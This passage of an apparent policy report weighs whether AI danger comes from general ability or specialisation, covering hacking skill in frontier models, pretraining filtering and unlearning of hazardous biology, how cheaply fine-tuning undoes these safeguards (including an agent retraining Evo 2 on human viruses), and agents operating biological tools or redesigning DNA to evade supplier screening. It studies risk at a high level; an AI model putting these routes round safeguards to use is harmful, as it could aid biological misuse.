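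These results are evidence against the idea that specialising in code is enough to make a model good at hacking. They don't weaken Millidge's argument, since Meta built CWM for programming, not attacks. CWM is also small, and its weakness at hacking may have more to do with size than with specialisation.

### Predicting the next jump

If general ability caused the jump in hacking skill, the next jump should come with the next large gain in general ability, whatever the developer was trying to improve. Other companies' models would gain the same skill when they caught up in general ability. Evaluators could use a general capability index to decide when to test, and they should expect sudden jumps in any field where tasks have many steps and one mistake makes the whole attempt fail.

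On Millidge's account, evaluators would do better to ask which practice tasks developers are building. Developers are most likely to build them in fields where a computer can check success cheaply and quickly. Hacking meets that condition much better than laboratory biology. A general index could miss a large gain in one field because the gain would barely move an average over many.

The two accounts also disagree about which models could catch up next. Millidge expects that existing open models could reach a similar level with the right training, probably within a year, by about April 2027. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic also expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available in 6 to 12 months, so rapid spread alone won't show who was right. A mid-sized open model that hacked as well as Mythos Preview but was ordinary at everything else would be strong evidence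 for Millidge's account. If each model that catches up in hacking has also caught up in general ability, Anthropic's account will look more likely.

Both accounts start from a capable general model. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning on attacks worked because the model could already program well, since a model that never succeeds at a task earns no rewards to learn from. But Opus 4.6 was also a general model, and it could hardly write an exploit. Because the label "general" applied to both Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April, nobody could have used it to decide which one to keep off the market.

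Evaluators also can't safely infer a model's hacking skill from its developer's choice of training tasks. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to selectively reduce hacking skill while training Opus 4.7, ITPro reported. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes the resulting model as stronger than Opus 4.6 overall but about level with it in cybersecurity. Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, but the model still learnt to write exploits. Evaluators should therefore test a strong general model for hacking even if they hear that it wasn't trained to hack.

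## Can a general model be kept ignorant in one dangerous field?

Anthropic left practice at a dangerous task out of Opus 5's training. A developer could also remove the hazardous knowledge itself. If this works, a model could be good at nearly everything and still be little help to someone who wants a biological weapon. In the invented population of 1,000 systems, it would be one of the 20 general systems that are not dangerous, and a rule based on generality would wrongly flag it as dangerous.

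Removing facts about biology has worked moderately well so far, at least in small models. There is much less reason to expect removal to work for hacking.

### Filtering before training, unlearning after it

Data filtering means removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The main difficulty is volume, since a modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. To build a blocklist, the researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from thousands of papers on hazardous biology. Software then searched every document for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need a second check and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples, checked the rest and discarded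 those it rated as probably hazardous. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

Unlearning starts with a trained model. Researchers collect one set of texts on the hazardous subject and another of harmless texts, then train the model further to scramble its internal activity on the hazardous texts while preserving it on the harmless ones. A method called circuit breaking pushes the activity on hazardous texts away from its original direction, while one called RMU pushes it towards a random pattern. Unlearning takes far less computation than training a new model, but it may only stop the model from using the knowledge, without removing it.

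### Language models that know less biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strong filter removed every document that the blocklist caught, 8 to 9% of the total, without using the classifier. A weaker version used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it removed about 5% of documents.

The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. These are easier to guess than they look, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options.

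| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing gives about 25%, and the filtered models did little or no better than that on the second test. On the multiple-choice test they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn general tricks for such questions. The ordinary scores hardly changed. But even the unfiltered model got fewer than half of the hazardous questions right, so there was little knowledge to remove.

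An Anthropic experiment found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, eliminating a third of the model's margin over random guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

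It was also hard to predict which filter would work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six classifiers at recognising hazardous documents that the team had generated as a test. But when the team added it to the filter as a second check, the resulting model did slightly *better* on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The generated documents were probably too different from real web pages for the test to be a good guide.

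### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so the effect of filtering has to survive further training. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but O'Brien and colleagues did. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking suppressed hazardous knowledge about equally well. They then trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model for its own use. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the new text had nothing to do with biological threats, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge did not change.

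They also trained the models on hazardous biology itself. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that a few thousand extra training steps cost an attacker very little, but they think the main obstacle is getting good data, and point out that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. Both points seem right, so the filter's durability depends mostly on how hard the missing text is to find, and a developer has little control over that.

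A company that keeps its model on its own servers is in a better position, because outsiders can't retrain the model as they like.

### Larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. A model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from quotations in English web pages. Removing every document that contains a medical phrase would throw away much harmless text, whereas a token filter can hide just the phrase.

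Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of its replies to a user described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Its score fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had more effect in larger models.

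Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to undo each method. Undoing token filtering in their largest model took about 13 times as much text as undoing RMU unlearning in a model of the same size. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found with their document filter. Both teams found that filtering was harder to undo than unlearning, but they tested different unlearning methods in different fields, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

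In this experiment, a model kept ignorant of medicine could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. It seems to have learnt to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. The filtered models were bad at telling one branch of medicine from another, however, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions in one branch and answer them in another.

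Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They tested filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Again, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased, but the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The researchers suggest the gap widens because a small model's skill in any field is mostly a grasp of ordinary language, which it can learn from other text, while a larger model also learns what is specific to the field, which filtering can remove.

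Researchers have also tested an alternative to filtering, in which the model gets a small extra module for each hazardous field. During training, text from that field mainly changes that module. The developer can then delete the virology module from the public version and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, one training run gives 16 versions of the model that differ in hazardous knowledge, and the label "general" fits them all equally well. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports good results from a similar method that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

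Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and better when some labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the filtered models predicted text from the removed fields as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training, while the modular model did only as well as the unfiltered model had after 60%. Unlearning again did badly, because further training on only about half a million tokens mostly reversed it.

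All these models are tiny by current standards. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that nobody has tested the modular method at the scale of leading models, and that the company does not use it in Claude. Rathi and Radford report that most leading companies do some filtering for safety. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found no company that had published precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

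### Putting the viruses back into biological models

Some developers of biological models use the same safeguard. Evo 2, which anyone can download, was trained on DNA from all the main branches of life and can analyse existing DNA sequences and generate new ones. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause disease in people.

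The exclusion worked on the model as released. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared Evo 2's predictions of how mutations affect human viruses with laboratory measurements. The average correlation was 0.034, which is almost zero. After further training on viral sequences, it rose to 0.164, which is still weak but much closer to the score of a comparable model trained without any exclusion.

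Training carried over better between closely related viruses. When the researchers held back one species and trained Evo 2 on others in the same genus, it soon predicted the missing species about as well as harmless DNA. When they held back a whole genus, its predictions improved only modestly in one virus family and not significantly in another. A developer therefore creates a real gap in the model's knowledge by removing a whole branch of the family tree rather than only a few species.

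Evo 2 may have kept part of the ability despite the filtering. Wei and colleagues could predict the effects of mutations from the model's internal activity, without retraining it, about as well as with a model trained without filtering. The filter evidently suppressed Evo 2's outputs more than its internal representations.

Restoring the knowledge no longer takes a biologist. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, describes a trial in March 2026. Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, asked the coding agent Claude Code to retrain Evo 2 on viruses that infect people. The retraining took one weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused.

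Retraining Evo 2 recovered only part of the missing ability. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Random guessing among the four letters of DNA would score 4. Median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the viruses used for training. On a small set of other viruses, it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which was not statistically significant. Lukosiute also had published code that was not available when Black did similar work earlier. Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk low because other public models already do better than the retrained Evo 2 on some of the tasks that matter for misuse. They worry that a more capable future model might have no better protection.

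Evo 2's developers released no unfiltered version, so nobody knows exactly how much the exclusion weakened it. Maiwald and colleagues ran the cleanest test, published in October 2026, by training protein models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. So filtering mainly affected predictions for viral proteins, and it had more effect in larger models, as in the language experiments.

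It was also easy to undo. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much bigger models. That figure excludes the work of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public, so the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on hardly exists here. Maiwald and colleagues, like Righetti and colleagues, conclude that controls on the models or on new hazardous data would also be needed. They also caution that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

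### Can a capable model look up or work out what is missing?

A model can use a fact it doesn't remember if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking failed even with the passage, so the two methods are useful together. However, no combination withstood both further training and access to the passage.

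This matters more now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information by searching, its user can too, so the model adds little. That is only partly convincing, because a novice may not know what to search for or how to read a technical paper, and a good general model can help with both.

Whether a model could infer the knowledge it lacks is harder to assess. In a LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' modular method, someone asked whether the method would stay useful once models could do this. A reply noted that a model would need to read millions of tokens of virology to make up for what it lacked. That would slow the model down but not stop it, and the delay will probably shrink.

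None of the published experiments can settle whether a general model can be kept ignorant in one dangerous field, because the models in them were small and poor at reasoning. The answer probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Nobody can deduce the result of a particular experiment on a particular virus from first principles, so someone has to do the experiment or read about it. But a program's own code contains everything needed to find a flaw in it.

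### Facts and skills

Filtering should therefore work best where a hazard depends on specific facts that appear in few documents and have little other use, as in some areas of biology. Even there, the material to be removed overlaps with neighbouring subjects. Filtering out medicine made Rathi and Radford's models slightly worse at biology, and Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter did most of its damage in ordinary chemistry and biology.

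Hacking depends much more on skills that a useful programming model needs anyway. A programmer who can read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do and fix its faults already has most of the skills an attacker needs. If a developer also removed every security fix from the training code, the model would probably write less secure programs.

The cybersecurity result from Roland and colleagues is not evidence to the contrary. They set apart research papers on cybersecurity and measured how well the model predicted such papers. They left ordinary computer code in the main training data and never asked the models to attack anything. They and Anthropic both warn that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with useful ones for any method to separate.

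Filtering also seems poorly suited to controlling a model's propensities. O'Brien and colleagues review experiments in which other researchers filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, but that a model can be rude or comply with harmful requests without such knowledge. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out papers on how an AI system might deceive people, but they have not tested the idea.

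Even in biology, the experiments mostly show that developers can remove facts. Much of the help a model could give with a real project would be planning and working out why an experiment failed, and it can learn those skills from harmless research. A filtered general model that knows almost nothing about dangerous viruses could still help someone who knows about them with laboratory work.

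## Are specialised biological models dangerous on their own, or only with a general model?

Most biological models have the opposite strengths to a filtered general model. They learn from DNA, proteins or the structures of molecules, and predict properties or propose new designs, sometimes better than any person could. They can't plan an experiment or explain a result, and most can do nothing outside their own area of biology.

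Specialised biological models are a good test of whether an AI system must be general to be dangerous. Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold as Superhuman narrow AI, and there are now more than a thousand AI tools for biology. If some of these tools are dangerous, a rule that covers only general systems will miss them.

### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

Much of the discussion starts from a distinction Sandbrink (2023) proposed in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* between large language models and "biological design tools", a new term for systems trained on biological data that can help design proteins or other biological agents. Language models would let more people cause the kinds of harm that are already possible, which biosecurity researchers now call raising the floor. Design tools would raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm an expert could cause.

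| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | A few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can cause the same harm |
| With design tools | A few people can cause worse harm | More people can cause the worse harm |

Sandbrink uses past failures to argue that language models could make biological weapons accessible to more people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo never produced a working anthrax weapon, although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant written instructions. An assistant that could troubleshoot experiments might have helped. The main obstacle to such help is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people rarely write down. According to Sandbrink, a language model can't give anyone manual skill, but it can explain small adjustments that published methods leave out and combine knowledge from several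 specialities.

Biological design tools might raise the ceiling of harm by helping an expert create a pathogen worse than any that evolution has produced. They might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more appealing to governments. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops.

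Sandbrink described most of these risks as speculative and expected language models and biological design tools to converge. Language models might make design tools easier to use, help turn designs into physical organisms, or eventually surpass the specialised tools at design.

On this account, a biological model without a general model is dangerous when an expert uses it but close to useless to a novice. The expert chooses the goal, judges the output and plans the experiments, which a general model might otherwise do. A biological model always needs either a person or a general model to do this work, and until recently it was always a trained person.

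### What experts have done with biological models

The best-known demonstration comes from chemistry. Fabio Urbina and colleagues used a drug-discovery model that normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), they described changing it to reward predicted toxicity instead. Within six hours the model had proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

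The system did not involve a language model, and nobody had built it to do harm. A drug-discovery model has to identify toxic molecules in order to avoid them, so the dangerous ability was a by-product of a useful one. Hazardous knowledge in language models arises in much the same way.

The number 40,000 makes the result sound worse than it was. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and many of the predictions may have been wrong. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to work out which molecules could be made, obtain the ingredients and produce the compound without being poisoned. Chemists already knew of extremely lethal compounds, so a longer list adds less to the danger than its length suggests.

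Genome models come closer to the ceiling that Sandbrink described. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that Evo models can take the start of a DNA sequence and continue it, designing a new protein or in some cases a complete genome. In 2025 King and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write genomes for new bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), some of which worked in the laboratory.

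Earlier that year, the US National Academies had concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing tools could design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but not an entirely new virus. The bacteriophages weaken that conclusion but don't overturn it. Bacteriophages can have very small genomes, and researchers can safely test large numbers of designs on bacteria. The team was also highly skilled and had to fine-tune the models on related viruses first. These conditions can't easily be reproduced for viruses that infect people, which Evo 2's developers had left out of its training data.

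Evo 2's predictions about human viruses also stayed weak after retraining. They are too unreliable for anyone to turn the model easily into a weapon today, according to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. (CITP is a technology policy centre at Princeton University.)

### The Global Risk Index

RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, surveyed the whole field of biological models to find out how common dangerous ones are, which a few striking cases can't show. They published their Global Risk Index in September 2025.

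*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) covers eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. The researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and selected 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They assessed what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could obtain it. They then combined these judgements into one score, which placed the tool in one of three bands.

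| Band | What it means | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High concern; the assessors recommend action | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action, after a follow-up assessment of the individual tool | 15 | 26% |
| The rest | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that several of the Red tools can predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity. Vaccine designers need the same predictions. A Red rating does not mean that anyone has used the tool to make something harmful or shown that it could be done. Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools need deeper assessment, such as computational tests.

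The composite score makes sense for that purpose, but it measures more than capability. A tool that anybody can download should score higher than an equally capable one that a company keeps to itself. Zakaria also reports that over 60% of the Red tools are open source. That is worrying, but it is partly a result of the scoring, since easy access helps make a tool Red.

The 23% figure doesn't apply to biological AI tools as a whole, because the team chose the 57 for being advanced. If none of the others would have been rated Red, the share for the whole field would be 13 out of 1,131, or about 1%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the others might also have been Red. In the invented population of 1,000 systems, about 1% of the narrow ones were dangerous too.

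Outsiders can't check the ratings because the index doesn't name the tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret the omission as a deliberate choice to avoid helping people misuse the tools. They also note that protein engineering had the most tools requiring immediate action.

The field is also changing quickly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found almost as many new tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date.

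### Who tests biological models?

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including the leading general language models. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release, and 2.3% had gone through a risk-related test. Leading language models made up most of both groups, although they were a tiny part of the sample. Epoch AI found some kind of safeguard in 95% of leading language models but in 1.4% of the other biological models.

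Developers test nearly every leading general model for dangerous biological abilities, but hardly any specialised ones. Much of this gap is reasonable, since most biological models could probably not do serious harm, and the university groups that build them have little money for safety testing. But it distorts the evidence on whether general systems are more dangerous. A list of models known to have such abilities would contain too many general models, even if they were no more likely to have them than specialised ones.

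### Between a design and a pathogen

A biological model produces a prediction or a design in a computer file. Someone then has to obtain the DNA, build the molecule or organism and test whether it works. Many designs fail at this stage, so users normally generate a large number, filter them by computer and test the best ones in a laboratory. With more accurate models, they would have to test fewer designs to find one that works.

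Data are another constraint. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 with modern hardware. The protein structures it learnt from took decades of laboratory work to collect and cost roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI also thinks that progress in biological models depends more on data than on computing power.

Models have much less data to learn from on many of the traits that would make a pathogen more dangerous. CITP's researchers could collect usable data on virulence (the severity of the disease a virus causes) for only one virus, influenza A. Righetti and colleagues consider the lack of data a strong bottleneck but are uncertain how far this applies. Some narrow but harmful task might need only a little data, and research funders are paying for large new datasets that could include hazardous material.

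NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a later assessment based on interviews with experts up to April 2026, described "steady, incremental progress". Biological models still made poor predictions about viral mutations and cases unlike their training data. Automated laboratories could run particular procedures but could not do the range of work a human researcher does. However, the experts expected that within two to five years, systems would design molecules, test them and retrain themselves on the results in a continuous loop. Such systems might remove the need for laboratory expertise.

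NTI also reports that specialised tools still outperformed large, broad biological models on particular tasks. In one comparison from November 2025, general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene would be, although fine-tuning might close the gap. So the narrower of two biological models may well be more capable at a particular hazardous task. In competitive programming and mathematics, by contrast, general models overtook specialised ones in about a year. This may be because general models had plenty of programs and proofs to learn from, while much of the relevant biology is either not in text or not known to anyone.

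### Agents that operate biological models

Most biological models are hard to use. A user has to choose the right model for the problem, format the data, fix software errors and interpret the output. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of CLTR, who expects researchers will soon hand this work to AI agents. The agents would use a set of narrow biological tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

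In June 2026 RAND published *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well agents can already do this. The team built the agents from seven general language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three that anyone can download.

The first part tested how well agents choose a tool. The researchers wrote 32 questions that asked for a tool with a particular function and 29 that described a biological project with some potential for harm. They asked each question twice, once with a list of 53 tools and once without. On the questions about a tool's function, six of the seven agents scored above 80% when given the list. On the project questions, many scores were between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but agents that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets covered different material, so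 the project questions may just have been harder.

In the second part, the agents had to operate two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked for immediate attention. One predicts how viruses might mutate to escape antibodies, and each agent had to use it to reproduce a type of calculation from a published paper. The other designs new proteins, and each agent had to run a demonstration of it on either a harmless fluorescent protein or an influenza virus protein. The agents made ten attempts at each version of each task.

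Most agents that tried these tasks could do them, but few succeeded every time. When they failed, they had usually understood what the software was for and taken a sensible approach, but made a single mistake, often in handling the data. On the fluorescent protein task, the downloadable models did about as well as the commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most of the virus tasks or were blocked by a filter, so the test gives little evidence of what two of the strongest models could have done.

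Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological information in the instructions, to imitate users with different levels of expertise. More information did not reliably help, and the agents did noticeably worse with it on the influenza protein. An expert may therefore find it hard to guess what to tell an agent.

The tasks were deliberately basic. The researchers had installed the software in advance, did not compare the agents with people, and did not check whether any of the designed proteins would work. The results therefore show that agents can operate these tools, but not that they can design anything useful with them. But each agent worked alone, and a user who pointed out mistakes could probably have rescued many of the failed attempts, even without knowing much about the tools.

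### Agents compared with expert biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) does compare models with people, but on other tasks. It tested eight general models, run as agents, on three tasks that combine biology with programming: designing DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence, writing a program for a laboratory robot, and redesigning fragments so that the safety checks used by DNA suppliers would miss them. The human experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and could program. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI.

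The experts averaged 0.33 out of 1 on designing fragments, 0.20 on programming the robot and 0.22 on avoiding the safety checks. Excluding refusals, every agent beat the median expert. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on designing fragments in all ten runs, and two other models did the same on the robot task. The agents were weakest at avoiding the safety checks, a task with no published method, and several of the newest models refused it every time.

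Beating the median expert means less when the average score is as low as 0.20, because the median may be close to zero. Some of the experts' mistakes were in programming rather than biology, and each task had only 9 to 13 people. The agents' perfect scores are better evidence that they are highly skilled at work that follows well-documented methods.

Some of that skill carried over to a real laboratory. In three experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot while a person passed the model photographs and error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly each time.

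However, the agents in *ABC-Bench* used ordinary software and no biological AI models, so the paper tested how well a general model can do the work that surrounds a biological model, but not what the two can do together. OpenAI has started to sell something closer to that combination, GPT-Rosalind, a language model built for biology that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. It was released to selected partners in April 2026. According to NTI, it beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in a biology benchmark. Its intended use is narrow, but like a coding agent it relies on broad abilities.

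### Novices in the laboratory

An agent can help with all the computer work, but somebody still has to handle the liquids and cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help with this lab work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions.

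| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and language models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Language models made no detectable difference to how many people completed the core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. But only nine people completed them, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The difference in success at growing cells narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059).

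Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to a large increase. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. On partial progress, the group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps.

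The participants' opinions suggest a modest benefit. Over the eight weeks, those with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models gave workable step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made mistakes on tasks that required analysing DNA sequences.

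Later agents seem to have largely overcome that last weakness, judging by their scores in *ABC-Bench*. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones do better on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. We expect that a repeat of the trial with current models would find a larger effect, though probably smaller than the test scores suggest, because the participants lacked more than knowledge.

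NTI mentions two other recent trials. One also found higher completion rates in the laboratory with language models but was too small to be conclusive. The other found substantial uplift on biological tasks done entirely on a computer, and operating a biological model is such a task. So if a general model makes a biological model more dangerous in a novice's hands, the effect should appear first in the quality of the designs and only later, if at all, in what the novice can make.

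### Three ways agents could change biological models

Sandbrink's division assumes that a biological model stays as its developers made it and that only experts can use it. Righetti and colleagues argue that agents undermine both assumptions, and describe three ways this could happen.

In the first, agents *use* biological models on somebody's behalf. RAND tested an early form of this. Agents make novices more capable by giving them access to tools they could not have run themselves. They can also extend what experts can achieve, because an expert with agents can generate and compare far more designs than before.

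In the second channel, agents *alter* biological models, for instance by retraining one to restore knowledge that its developers had removed. The weekend project on Evo 2 did this, although it only partially restored the ability. A model's danger therefore depends on what it could be altered to do as well as on what it can do when released.

In the third, agents *build* new biological models, perhaps for one harmful purpose. Three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, so a small team can already do the engineering. Agents that are good at machine learning could speed it up. How much this would add to the danger depends largely on what data are available, because even an agent that writes excellent code can't train a model on measurements that nobody has made.

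In the second and third channels, a general model produces the specialised one, whereas in the usual account it makes a specialised model's dangerous ability easier to use. A dangerous specialised model could then appear without any laboratory or company having decided to develop it, and it would not be on any list of known tools.

So far, researchers have shown that agents can operate some existing tools and can retrain at least one with a person supervising, but not that an agent has helped anyone produce a harmful design that an expert couldn't have produced without it.

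### Testing the pair

The usual practice is to test a general model for dangerous knowledge and, occasionally, a biological model for dangerous predictions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a combination may have abilities that are "not readily apparent" when evaluators test each model in isolation. (The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for leading AI companies.)

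A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose evaluators give novices and experts a harmless but difficult protein-design project and measure how many succeed with no AI, with either a specialised biological model or a general model, and with both.

| Invented success rates | No AI | General model only | Biological model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 4% | 2% | 25% |
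| Experts | 30% | 35% | 60% | 70% |

For novices, the general model alone adds 3 percentage points to the success rate and the biological model alone adds 1. Adding these gains to the 1% baseline would predict a 5% success rate with both models, but the actual rate is 25%. The other 20 points come from the combination, so testing each model separately would miss them. The novices needed the biological model to produce a design, and they needed the general model to operate the biological model.

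For experts, adding the separate gains predicts 65%, close to the actual 70%. Most of their gain comes from the biological model, because they can already do the work that a novice would need the general model for. If the real figures looked like these, a biological model would be dangerous on its own in the hands of an expert, but a novice would also need a general model, as Sandbrink's division implies.

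None of the studies above tested all four conditions. Hong and colleagues compared novices with and without general models. Lee and colleagues combined general and biological models but involved no users. A trial with all four conditions would be the most useful next experiment, and researchers could run it safely by using a harmless protein and a task done entirely on a computer.

Testing every combination of tool and agent would take a lot of work. Evaluators would need 64 tests to assess the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index and the seven agents in RAND's test separately, but 399 to pair each tool with each agent. Real projects may also use several biological tools in sequence, which would add more combinations. Evaluators will have to choose, and it seems sensible to start by pairing the Red tools with the most capable agents.

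They would also have to repeat the tests, because each new agent can change what the existing tools make possible. A biological model that was safe to release in 2024, when only a few hundred specialists could run it, might not be safe once any competent agent can. By then its developers can't withdraw it, because people may already have downloaded it.

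## What harm do specialised systems do outside biology?

Biological models are worrying because they may do things that few people can, but many other specialised systems cause harm with ordinary abilities. Harm can come from high ability, when a system does something better or much faster than people can; from wide deployment, when a modest ability reaches many people; or from human reliance, when people act on a system's output without checking it. Capability tests detect high ability, but not wide deployment or human reliance.

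### Persuasion: size or targeted training?

Persuasion is on the standard list of dangerous capabilities. If it depended mainly on general ability, the largest models would be the main concern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested this on 76,977 UK adults. Most talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

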